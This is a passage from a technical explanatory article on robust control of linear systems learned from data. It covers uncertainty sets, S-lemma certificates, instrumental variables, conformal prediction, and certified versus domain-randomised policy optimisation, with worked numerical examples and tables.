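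An ellipse has no corners to check. The S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved, takes the place of the corner check. Let f and g be quadratic functions, with g positive at some point. Then f ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0 if and only if some number α ≥ 0 makes f − αg ≥ 0 everywhere. In the example, g = 1 − E describes the ellipse and f = 1 − (a−1.5b)² has to be positive on it. With α = 1,

f − g = 0.5 + 0.5(b−1)²,

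which is at least 0.5 everywhere, so f is at least 0.5 on the whole ellipse.

With several states, the noise bound and the decrease condition are both matrix inequalities that are quadratic in (A, B). The matrix S-lemma of van Waarde and colleagues covers this case. A gain K and a matrix P work for every model in the set if and only if there are numbers α ≥ 0 and β > 0 such that

P − (A+BK)P(A+BK)' − α(Φ − WW') − βI

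is positive semidefinite for all matrices A and B, where W is the noise that (A, B) implies. (The Lyapunov function here is x'P⁻¹x.) Setting L = KP turns this into an LMI in P, L, α and β. It has 3n + m rows for n states and m inputs, however long the record is. The theorem needs at least one model whose noise lies strictly inside the bound in every direction.

This LMI is exact only for common quadratic certificates. If it has no solution, no gain has a common quadratic certificate for the whole set, but some gain may still stabilise every model. Proving that such a gain does so would require a certificate that depends on (A, B), which van Waarde and colleagues leave to future work. Exactness also requires a single quadratic constraint. If the engineer adds separate limits on some entries of A, each limit needs its own multiplier, and the resulting test is in general only sufficient.

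In their first experiment, van Waarde and colleagues simulated an unstable system with three states and two inputs, with 20 steps per record. The squared length of each noise vector was at most ε. The LMI gave a stabilising gain for all 100 records at ε = 0.5, for 82 at ε = 2 and for 73 at ε = 2.4. Some failures may come from a loose noise bound. The experiment used Φ = TεI, as if the noise could have its full strength in every direction at every step. For noise drawn uniformly from a three-dimensional ball, the expected energy in each direction is a fifth of what this bound allows.

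A loose noise bound also limits how much a longer record can shrink the set. The set is centred on the least-squares estimate, and its squared width is proportional to the gap between the assumed noise energy per sample and the residual energy per sample of the least-squares fit. If the bound is 35% too high, this gap does not close as T grows, and with steady excitation the set stops shrinking. In a second experiment, with a fighter aircraft model and 750 samples, the assumed energy per sample was lowered from 1.35 to 1.22 times the noise variance at one noise level. This should narrow the set by about a fifth, and it reduced the squared measure of closed-loop noise amplification from 3.58 to 2.71, where 1.00 is the best possible value for a known model. With twice the noise amplitude and the looser bound, the LMI had no solution.

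### When the sensors are noisy too

Sensor errors cause a bias that more data does not remove. Take x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + ω(k), where the noise ω has variance 0.02, and let the sensor report y(k) = x(k) + v(k), where v also has variance 0.02. The measurements satisfy

y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + ω(k) + v(k+1) − 0.9v(k).

Least squares assumes the noise on the right is uncorrelated with y(k), but both contain v(k). The variance of x is about 0.105 and sensor noise raises the variance of y to 0.125, so the estimate tends to 0.9·0.105/0.125, or about 0.76. The engineer would conclude that disturbances die out much faster than they do.

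The previous measurement y(k−1) can be used to remove the bias, because its sensor error does not appear in the equation. If we multiply both sides by y(k−1) and average over a long record, the noise terms tend to zero, and the ratio of the average of y(k+1)y(k−1) to the average of y(k)y(k−1) tends to 0.9. Statisticians call a signal used this way an instrument.

In Part I of the study whose second part introduces the cell-wise certificates, Modares uses instruments to build an uncertainty set. The method assumes that both noises are Gaussian and independent over time, with unknown covariances, and that the true matrices lie in a known polytope, such as a box. It then works as follows:

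1. For each candidate (A, B) in the polytope, the method computes the implied noise y(k+1) − Ay(k) − Bu(k). Every candidate reproduces the record with its own implied noise, so a perfect fit excludes nothing.

2. The true model's implied noise is unrelated to the instruments, so its average product with them is close to zero. The method discards a candidate if this average exceeds a statistical limit. In the scalar example, the candidate 0.8 leaves an extra 0.1·y(k) in the noise, and the average tends to about 0.0095 instead of zero.
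3. The limit depends on the unknown noise covariance, so the method starts from a cautious upper bound on it. The surviving models imply a smaller bound, which lowers the limit and may exclude more models. The steps then repeat.

For the settings in the simulation, the true model stays in the uncertainty set through every round with a probability of at least 98%. Repeating the steps does not lower this confidence, but it removes only the slack in the initial covariance bound, not the uncertainty due to a finite record. That uncertainty shrinks in proportion to √(log T/T).

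The simulated system has three states and one input, and a box gives each of the twelve matrix entries a range of 0.20. The table gives medians over 100 records of each length, with y(k−1) and the current input as the only instrument.

| Samples | Covariance bound, first round | Covariance bound, last round | Average range per entry | Range if the covariance were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 973 times too high | 246 times | 0.200 | 0.182 |
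| 500 | 642 times | 55 times | 0.200 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 620 times | 2.6 times | 0.153 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 542 times | 1.26 times | 0.065 | 0.058 |

With up to 500 samples, the result is typically still the original box. The set contained the true model in all 600 records, including those of two other lengths. The guarantee allows an average of 12 failures, so the confidence limits are cautious. The noise met the method's assumptions exactly, so this result checks the mathematics but not how well the assumptions fit a real machine.

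Past inputs can serve as a second instrument, which helps most when old measurements carry little information, such as when a state's past values stop affecting it almost immediately. In a variant with such a state and 5,000 samples, adding the second instrument cut the average range from 0.155 to 0.047.

A controller that runs during the recording passes the sensor error into the input, so the instrument must use only the random signal that the engineer adds to the input. In one such experiment with stronger sensor noise, the least-squares error levelled off at 0.32, while the instrument's error fell to 0.047 at 5,000 samples.

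### Sets for systems that nobody has measured

Sometimes the controller is for a machine with no data of its own, such as a new design. In *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2024) predict the machine's matrices [A B] from its design specifications and use conformal prediction to put an uncertainty set around the prediction. They train a predictor on some earlier designs and measure its error on others, the calibration designs. The error is the operator norm of the difference between the predicted and actual matrices, which is the largest factor by which this difference can stretch a vector.

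With N calibration designs and a permitted failure rate α, the radius q is the k-th smallest calibration error, where k is (N+1)(1−α) rounded up. For 99 designs and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest error. If the new design comes from the same source as the calibration designs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is at most q with a probability of at least 95%. This requires no assumption about the form of the error distribution, but with fewer than 19 designs, no finite radius guarantees 95%.

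The 95% is an average over new draws, so the set may fail much more often for one unusual kind of design. It also does not apply to a design from a different source. The probability in Modares is instead over repeated records of one fixed system.

The calibration matrices are themselves estimates. Patel and colleagues obtain them by least squares and treat the resulting gap separately. Sensor noise would bias these estimates as described above, and the predictor could learn the same bias, in which case the calibration errors could be small even though the estimates were biased.

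The set is a ball, which treats all directions alike. That can be costly. In the running example with no input, a ball around A(0.5) that contains every η within r of 0.5 has radius at least r. It therefore also contains the matrix

[0.4 0.5+r; 0.5+r 0.4],

which, as an earlier section showed, is unstable from r = 0.1 on, so even an adapted certificate cannot cover the ball. Patel and colleagues look for a single gain that stabilises the whole ball, and bound the extra cost of this caution by a quantity that grows with the set.

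| Source of the set | Main assumptions | Confidence | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering tolerances | The limits are right | None stated | Box or other polytope |
| van Waarde and colleagues | Exact states, known bound on the noise | Certain if the bound holds | Ellipsoid, or its matrix version |
| Modares | Independent Gaussian noise, known outer polytope | At least 98% in the simulation, over repeated records | Polytope cut by curved convex sets |
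| Patel and colleagues | New system drawn like the calibration systems | At least 1−α, over new draws | Ball around a prediction |

The shape of the uncertainty set affects the choice of certificate. A polytope suits corner checks and cells, while an ellipsoid suits the S-lemma. Modares encloses the curved part of the set in a polytope, which adds back some models that the data had excluded.

### More data or a more flexible certificate

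When no common certificate exists, the engineer can shrink the set by collecting more data or let the certificate vary over the set. Suppose that 1,000 samples show that η is within 0.8 of 0.5 in the running example, and that this bound shrinks in proportion to √(log T/T), where T is the number of samples. A common certificate for the zero gain needs a bound below 0.3, which takes about 9,400 samples. The slack-matrix certificate from an earlier section, which varies over the set, works for bounds up to about 0.87, so the first 1,000 samples are enough.

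A smaller set has other benefits. Pasdar and Yaghmaie must assume that one gain stabilises every system in the support, which they note can hold when the systems differ little. In Part II, Modares shows that the excess cost of the trained gain falls to a floor that depends on the measurement noise and on how much the optimal solutions for the sampled systems differ.

But data can shrink the set only when the uncertainty comes from not knowing the parameters of a fixed system. If the controller must serve many machines with different masses, or one vehicle with different loads, the set has to contain all of them, however precisely the engineer measures each one. The engineer then needs a different gain or, if the parameter stays constant or changes slowly or rarely enough, an adapted certificate.

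### If the true parameter lies outside

The true parameter can lie outside the set because the noise bound was too low, because the record was among the 2% for which the set is allowed to miss the parameter, or because the machine changed after the recording. The proof then no longer applies, but the system may still be stable. In the three-step example, if the engineer assumes a noise energy of at most 0.6, the set excludes the true system, which fits the data only with a noise energy of 0.75. The gain −1.5 still stabilizes the true system, giving a closed loop of −0.5.

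Strict inequalities leave a margin that the engineer can compute. If the true noise energy exceeds the bound Φ by at most δ in every direction, Φ − WW' is no lower than −δI. The matrix inequality of van Waarde and colleagues then gives

P − (A+BK)P(A+BK)' ≥ (β − αδ)I,

so the certificate remains valid as long as δ is below β/α. Their printed solution for the three-step example has α = 1.1 and β = 0.18, a margin of 0.16. With P = 1, the calculation above gave α = 1 and β = 0.5, a margin of 0.5 for the same gain. No proof can do better, because at a noise energy of 1.5 the set includes a = 2.5 and b = 1, whose closed loop is exactly 1. A solver can look for the largest margin by fixing α = 1 and maximising β, which is still a convex problem.

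The margin also depends on the type of certificate. All three certificates in the next table cover the running example for every frozen η from 0 to 1. A separate calculation shows how far beyond 1 their formulas still prove stability.

| Certificate | Valid up to η of about |
|---|---|
| Four rectangles | 1.008 |
| Affine, P(η) = [η+0.1 0; 0 1.1−η] | 1.087 |
| Two ellipses | 1.246 |
| Actual limit of frozen stability | 1.544 |

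Such margins help only if the engineer has some idea of how wrong the set might be. The record can sometimes reveal an error. In the three-step example, every model needs a noise energy of at least 0.5 to fit the record, so an assumed bound below 0.5 leaves an empty set. A bound between 0.5 and 0.75 is also wrong, but the set it leaves is not empty and looks normal.

Modares develops this idea into a test with a known error rate. Each instrument gives its own set of plausible models. If the assumptions hold, all these sets contain the true model, so an empty intersection means some assumption is false. With the settings above, the probability of a false alarm is at most 2%. The test needs at least two instruments, because a single instrument's set always contains its own estimate and so is never empty.

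The simulation tested the method on process noise that was correlated over time, which invalidates y(k−1) as an instrument but not the past inputs. Each case had 20 records:

- With a correlation of 0.95 between successive noise values, the test rejected every record of 5,000 samples or more.
- With a correlation of 0.8, it rejected every record of 20,000 samples.
- With 1,000 samples, it rejected none.
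- With a single instrument, it rejected at most 5%.

Passing the test is therefore weak evidence when the record is short. The test also misses any error that shifts all the instruments' estimates to the same wrong value. It can miss a misplaced starting box too. With 1,000 samples and a very wide box, the data alone narrow each entry to a range of about 0.20, so a true value 0.05 outside a tighter box would probably not produce an empty intersection. No test on an old record can detect that the machine has changed since.

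## What do the certificates guarantee when conditions differ from training?

Conditions can differ from training in three ways. The parameter may lie in the uncertainty set but have been rare or absent in training. It may lie outside the set. Or the real system may do something that the model leaves out, so that no parameter value describes it. A certificate for the whole uncertainty set covers only the first case.

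The cart from the first section illustrates all three. Its controller has gain K = [−0.25 −1], and a common certificate covers every push strength b between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose training used only values of b close to 1.

| Condition | Kind of shift | Covered by the certificate? | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | Allowed but rare | Yes | Comes to rest |
| b = 2 | Outside the set | No | Comes to rest anyway |
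| b = 2.5 | Outside the set | No | Unstable |
| b = 1, push arrives one step late | Omitted dynamics | No | Unstable |

With the delay, u(k) = Kx(k−1), and the closed loop has three eigenvalues, the roots of z³ − 2z² + 2z − 0.75. One root is about 0.68, and the other two have an absolute value of about 1.05, so the cart swings further each time. The wide tolerance for b does not protect against this, because no value of b has the effect of a delay. An engineer who expects the delay can add the previous input to the state and search for a new certificate.

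### A gain that fails where training rarely goes

Modares tests rare parameters on the three-state system described earlier. Both coupling entries are 0.5 in the true system, but the controller's designer knows only that each lies between 0.05 and 0.95, and the 100 recorded samples do not narrow that range. The training distribution is a Gaussian centred on the middle of the set.

The certified method trains on a fixed batch of 40 models. It is compared with the policy gradient method from *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026), which draws new models at every step and follows the average gradient of their LQR costs, with no constraint on the gain. Both methods start from the gain [−0.398 −0.455 0.002].

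Policy gradient, trained on 64 new models at each of 1,000 steps, ends at the gain [−0.248 −0.275 −0.072]. This gain stabilises all 20,000 models that Modares then draws from the training distribution, with a largest spectral radius of 0.96. Over the whole uncertainty set, the largest spectral radius is 1.11, so the gain fails to stabilise some models in the set. The certified method ends at [−0.380 −0.424 0.002], which has a largest spectral radius of 0.98 over the whole set and an average cost 8.2% higher than policy gradient's.

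The models that policy gradient destabilises form a corner of the set where both couplings are strong. A separate calculation puts the limit of stability at about 0.86 when the two couplings are equal and the other entries have their true values. Longer training would probably not reveal the problem. Policy gradient already used 64,000 draws, and a region with a probability of one in 100,000 has a 53% chance of never appearing in that many.

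The true system is stable under both gains, with spectral radii of about 0.51 for the certified gain and 0.65 for the other. The experiment therefore shows that the second gain lacks a guarantee, not that it fails on the real plant. The designer also chose the Gaussian, so the low probability of dangerously strong couplings is assumed rather than measured. If the real couplings are strong, they stay strong, so the policy-gradient controller fails every time.

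### How the algorithm keeps every gain certified

Each round starts by calculating two matrices for each of the 40 models. P measures the future cost from each state, and X, the covariance of the state, measures how far the noise spreads it. With P and X held fixed, the change in average cost is approximately a quadratic function of the change in the gain, and minimizing that function gives a proposed new gain. Pasdar and Yaghmaie's policy iteration proposes gains in much the same way. Modares adds two checks.

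The stability check uses the polytope of certified gains, which the algorithm prepares before training. If the proposed gain lies outside the polytope, the algorithm minimises the same quadratic function again, but only over gains inside it. The polytope is convex and contains the starting gain, so every gain on the line segment between the old gain and the new one is also certified. The algorithm can therefore shorten a step without losing the proof. By induction, every gain it produces stabilises every model in the uncertainty set, whichever 40 models the batch contains.

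In the two-state example with four rectangles, suppose the input reaches only the second state, the current gain is [−0.2 −0.4], which is certified, and the unconstrained minimum is at [0.1 0.2]. The gain at the minimum is stable at η = 0 and η = 1 but unstable at η = 0.45, where the closed-loop spectral radius is 1.06. On the straight line from the current gain to the minimum, the last certified gain is K = 0, two thirds of the way along. The algorithm need not choose K = 0, because another point on the polytope's boundary may have a lower predicted cost.

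The other check concerns cost. A new gain changes X, which the quadratic function holds fixed, so a large step could raise the true cost although the prediction was a fall. To limit this error, Modares uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in the gain alters the probability distribution of the next state. For a change D in the gain, and without sensor noise, the measure is

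F = trace(W⁻¹·BD·X·(BD)'),

where W is the covariance of the process noise. Let ξ be the largest eigenvalue of W⁻¹X, and let

φ = F + 2√(F(ξ−1)).

If φ is below 1, the new covariance lies between X/(1+φ) and X/(1−φ). For example, take one state with x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + w(k) and noise variance 1. Then X = 1/(1−0.64), or about 2.78. If a new gain changes 0.8 to 0.82, F is about 0.0011 and φ is 0.09, so X can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.91, or about 1.099. The new variance is 3.05, 1.099 times the old one, so the bound is exact here.

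The algorithm shortens any step that could change X by more than a chosen fraction for some model in the set. It also adds curvature to the quadratic function to cover the remaining error, which makes the prediction an upper bound on the true change in cost. Every accepted step is therefore guaranteed to lower the average cost over the batch, so the algorithm doesn't need to evaluate that cost to check. When the Fisher check has shortened a step, the algorithm may try longer ones in the same direction if they stay in the polytope.

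In the simulation, the algorithm stopped after 97 rounds. The stability check changed the proposal in every round because the unconstrained minimum always lay outside the certified set. The Fisher check shortened the first 46 steps. The final gain lies on the boundary of the polytope, where two of the 21 inequalities hold with equality. Modares proves that the method converges to a stationary point, a gain that no small certified change improves to first order, but does not prove that this point is the best one. The convergence-rate theorem applies only if the limit is in the polytope's interior, so it does not cover this run.

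The certificates guarantee stability at each parameter value, but performance only on average. A stable system can still recover slowly. With a spectral radius of 0.98, for example, a disturbance can take about 34 steps to halve. Modares includes a separate term for how far the cost at one parameter value may exceed the average, and more training samples do not remove that term.

### Does 0.98 agree with the certificates?

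The reported worst spectral radius, 0.98, does not fit the rates λ listed in the section on cells. The final gain belongs to the family of polyhedra with those rates, the slowest of which is 0.96. If a closed loop maps a set into a copy of itself scaled by 0.96, its spectral radius is at most 0.96. Modares does not explain the difference.

Suppose both couplings are 0.95 and the other ten entries differ from their true values by up to 0.01, the half-width of the prior range. At the worst such point, the printed final gain has a spectral radius of about 0.976, so the listed rate of 0.96 cannot hold there. Rounding does not explain the discrepancy. The starting gain has a spectral radius of about 0.955 at that point, which fits the listed rate. Perhaps the listed rates belong to the starting gain, for which Modares built the polyhedra, and the training used looser rates. Those would still prove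 stability if they were below 1.

The gain itself appears to be sound, because a much simpler certificate covers it. Take

V(x) = x₁² + 1.67x₂² + 0.084x₃².

For every model in that range, each step reduces V to at most about 97% of its previous value. One can check this by rescaling the second state by 1.29 and the third by 0.29, so that V becomes the ordinary squared length. In these coordinates, the closed-loop matrix's block for the first two states has norm at most 0.972. The blocks that link these states to the third have norms of at most 0.064, and each step multiplies the third state's own contribution by at most 0.512. Together, these bounds keep the norm of the whole matrix below 0.99.

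This V is a common quadratic certificate: it does not depend on the parameter, so it proves stability even if the couplings change at every step. The final gain therefore did not need a separate certificate for each cell. In the two-state example, the couplings add up to 1, so only one can be strong at a time, and the danger comes from alternating between them. In the simulation, both can be strong at once, and the fixed model with both at 0.95 is already close to the worst case, so an adapted certificate could improve little on the common one.

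Modares does not compare the method with a design LMI that solves for a single P. Such a baseline might have found a gain with the same or lower cost. The experiment supports checking the whole uncertainty set during training, but it gives no evidence that dividing the set into cells improved the result. The evidence is also limited to one preprint and one simulated system with three states and no sensor noise.

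### What does the extra 8.2% buy?

Modares attributes the higher average cost to the requirement of robust stability, but part of the increase could come from certificates that reject usable gains. A rough test is to move in a straight line from the certified gain towards the policy-gradient gain. At the worst point described above, the loop becomes unstable about a sixth of the way along. If the cost is roughly quadratic along this line, stopping just before instability would reduce the extra cost from 8.2% to about 5.7%, with no margin left. Most of the extra cost on this line is therefore needed for stability, though a stable gain with a lower cost may exist elsewhere.

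The comparison depends on how one calculates the average. An unstable closed loop has infinite LQR cost, so if the training distribution gives the dangerous corner any probability, the exact average cost of the policy-gradient gain is infinite. The finite comparison must then come from a sample that misses the corner. If the distribution excludes the corner, the average is finite but leaves out models that the data allow.

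The estimated noise also affects performance. The certified method trains with a noise covariance of about 1.35, 0.88 and 0.16 for the three states, while the true value is 0.02 for each. Multiplying all three by the same number would not change the best gain, but the estimates are too high by different factors, so the training gives too much weight to disturbances of the first state.

### What domain randomization proves without a certificate

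Training on an average has good theoretical support. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* shows that, with a suitable sampling distribution, the excess cost of the trained gain falls at the best possible rate as data accumulate. Certainty equivalence, which designs the gain as if the estimated model were exact, achieves the same rate. Robust control, which designs for the worst model in the set, can be too conservative when data are plentiful. It does better with little data because it can stabilise the system even when the estimates are coarse. The simulation by Modares is close to this low-data case, with 100 samples and couplings that could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

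Whether training finds the best average gain is a separate question. For a single known system, the LQR cost has a property called gradient domination: the excess cost is at most a constant times the squared length of the gradient. A point with zero gradient is then a global minimum, so moving downhill cannot end in a false one. Fujinami and colleagues point out that nobody has shown this for an average over several systems. They recover it when the systems are nearly identical. In their normalised units, the matrices [A B] of any two systems may differ by at most

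1/(500,000·τ·p^(11/2)),

where τ is at least 1 and p is the trace of the optimal cost matrix. With three states, p is at least 3, so the permitted difference is at most five billionths. They acknowledge that the condition excludes systems that a single gain could stabilise, and leave open whether a weaker condition would do.

Nguyen-Le and Matni extend the result to training that draws new systems at every step. If the batches are large enough and the starting gain stabilises every system in the support, the method brings the excess cost below a chosen limit with high probability, and the intermediate gains keep a finite average cost. Halving that limit requires roughly four times as many systems per batch. The proof also needs nearly identical systems, a condition they call very restrictive.

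Their experiment goes far beyond that condition. The task is to balance a pole on a cart, with pole lengths drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, and they tune the step size by trial instead of taking it from the theorem. Over 1,000 trials with eight systems per step, drawing new systems gives a lower cost and less variation between final gains than keeping the same eight, but takes 40.5 seconds on average instead of 33.1. The new draws are thus worth the extra time for average performance, but they come from the same distribution, so they rarely include systems from its low-probability regions.

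All these methods need a starting gain that stabilises the systems. Fujinami and colleagues find one by discount annealing. They multiply A and B by √γ, starting with γ small enough that even zero gain gives a low cost. For example, a state that doubles at every step becomes stable without input once γ is below 0.25. Policy gradient then improves the gain for the scaled systems, γ rises a little, and the process repeats until γ reaches 1. Fujinami and colleagues prove, under the same condition that the systems are nearly identical, that the process ends after finitely many rounds with a gain that stabilises all the sampled systems.

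Policy iteration takes larger steps in better directions than policy gradient, but Pasdar and Yaghmaie guarantee stability only for the sampled systems. Their proof relies on small enough changes not destabilising a stable matrix, and it gives no formula for the largest safe step. They also assume gradient domination to get fast convergence, without proving that their example satisfies it.

That example uses 50 sampled inverted pendulums, with mass m and length l each between 0.75 and 1.25. A separate calculation shows that one starting gain, [−16 −40], stabilises the pendulum when m·l is below 1.6. The largest possible value is 1.5625, so this gain only just covers the whole range. The gain [−15 −40] fails when m·l is 1.5 or more, which happens for about 0.5% of pendulums, and 50 random samples have a 78% chance of including none of them. Training moves the gain away from the stability limit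 because the cost rises steeply near it. This gives some protection but does not prove that the trained gain stabilises every pendulum in the range.

| Method | Models used in training | Where stability is proven | What convergence requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujinami and colleagues | Fixed sample | On the sample | Nearly identical systems |
| Nguyen-Le and Matni | New sample at each step | On the support, with high probability | Nearly identical systems and large batches |
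| Pasdar and Yaghmaie | Fixed sample | On the sample | Smooth cost; gradient domination for a rate |
| Modares | Fixed sample | On the whole uncertainty set | Certified starting gain; an interior limit for a rate |

### When the distribution itself may be wrong

Distributionally robust certificates offer a guarantee between these two kinds. The designer requires the certificate to hold with a chosen probability under every distribution in a set, called the ambiguity set. This set commonly contains all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the empirical distribution of the measured samples. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other.

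For example, let ẋ = (ξ−1)x, where ξ is an unknown constant, and take V = x². Then V̇ = 2(ξ−1)x², so V decreases exactly when ξ is below 1. Suppose the largest ξ measured across ten machines is 0.6, and the designer wants V to decrease with a probability of at least 90%. A new distribution breaks this requirement only if it puts more than 10% of its probability at 1 or above. The smallest shift that reaches this limit moves the top tenth of the measured distribution from 0.6 to 1, a Wasserstein distance of 0.1·0.4 = 0.04. The certificate therefore tolerates any shift up to that distance. For a 99% requirement, the tolerated distance falls to 0.004.

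*Distributionally Robust Lyapunov Function Search Under Uncertainty* (Long, Yi and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to search for Lyapunov functions from a finite number of disturbance samples when the real disturbances may follow a different distribution. It turns the requirement into sum-of-squares conditions for polynomial systems and into a training objective for neural networks. In *Distributionally Robust Policy and Lyapunov-Certificate Learning* (2024), Long, Cortés and Atanasov train the controller together with the certificate. They cannot directly compute a condition on all distributions in the ambiguity set, so they replace it with stricter convex conditions that involve only the samples. They test the result on two simulated control problems with parameter distributions that differ from the training samples, and compare it with a method that ignores uncertainty and with several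 reinforcement learning methods.

Such tests show that a controller copes with the shifts the experimenters chose. The formal guarantee depends on the radius of the ambiguity set, which has to cover both sampling error and any later change in the distribution. With d > 2 uncertain parameters, the sampling error generally shrinks only like N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples. With twelve parameters, halving the error can take about 4,000 times as many samples. The designer has to choose the part of the radius that covers later change, because that change can't be estimated from samples.

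For a frozen parameter, a Lyapunov proof needs the guarantee that "with a probability of 90%, V decreases at every state". The guarantee that "at every state, V decreases with a probability of 90%" is weaker, because different parameter values may cause the failures at different states, so that every machine has some state at which V increases. In the small example the two guarantees agree, because the same values of ξ fail at every state.

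The policy-gradient gain in the simulation by Modares shows how small a dangerous shift can be. The unstable corner lies about 0.5 from the centre of the set, measured in the two couplings. Moving 1% of the probability from the centre to this corner makes one machine in a hundred unstable, but changes the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of only about 0.005. A distributionally robust certificate with a radius larger than this distance would have to reject the gain under a 99% requirement, but might accept it under a 95% requirement.

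### Worst case or high probability?

A worst-case certificate does not require a probability distribution over the parameters. This makes it suitable for a single machine with an unknown but fixed parameter, because that machine's stability does not depend on how common its parameter is elsewhere. It is also suitable for large numbers of machines. If a controller is stable for 99% of parameter values and runs on 1,000 machines, about ten of them will be unstable until somebody changes the controller or the machine. When conditions are redrawn over time, even a small daily risk of an unstable condition adds up.

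A worst-case certificate needs a bounded parameter set and becomes harder to satisfy as that set grows. A Gaussian parameter is unbounded, so a designer has to truncate its distribution, and a cautious cutoff can leave a set so large that no single gain stabilises every model in it. Even when such a gain exists, it sacrifices performance on every machine to protect against models that may not occur. A probabilistic guarantee handles unbounded parameters and may allow a less conservative gain. Checking it by sampling also avoids having to check every corner of the parameter set, whose number grows as parameters are added.

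The choice depends on how much damage an unstable machine would do and on where the distribution comes from. If failures are minor and recoverable, and the distribution comes from measurements of many similar machines, an extra 8% in running cost may be hard to justify. If the distribution was only a convenient choice for training, as the Gaussian was here, its probabilities don't justify accepting an unstable corner. Modares combines the two approaches, using the uncertainty set to decide which gains are allowed and the distribution to decide which of those has the lowest running cost. A badly chosen distribution therefore raises the running cost but cannot make the controller unstable inside the set.
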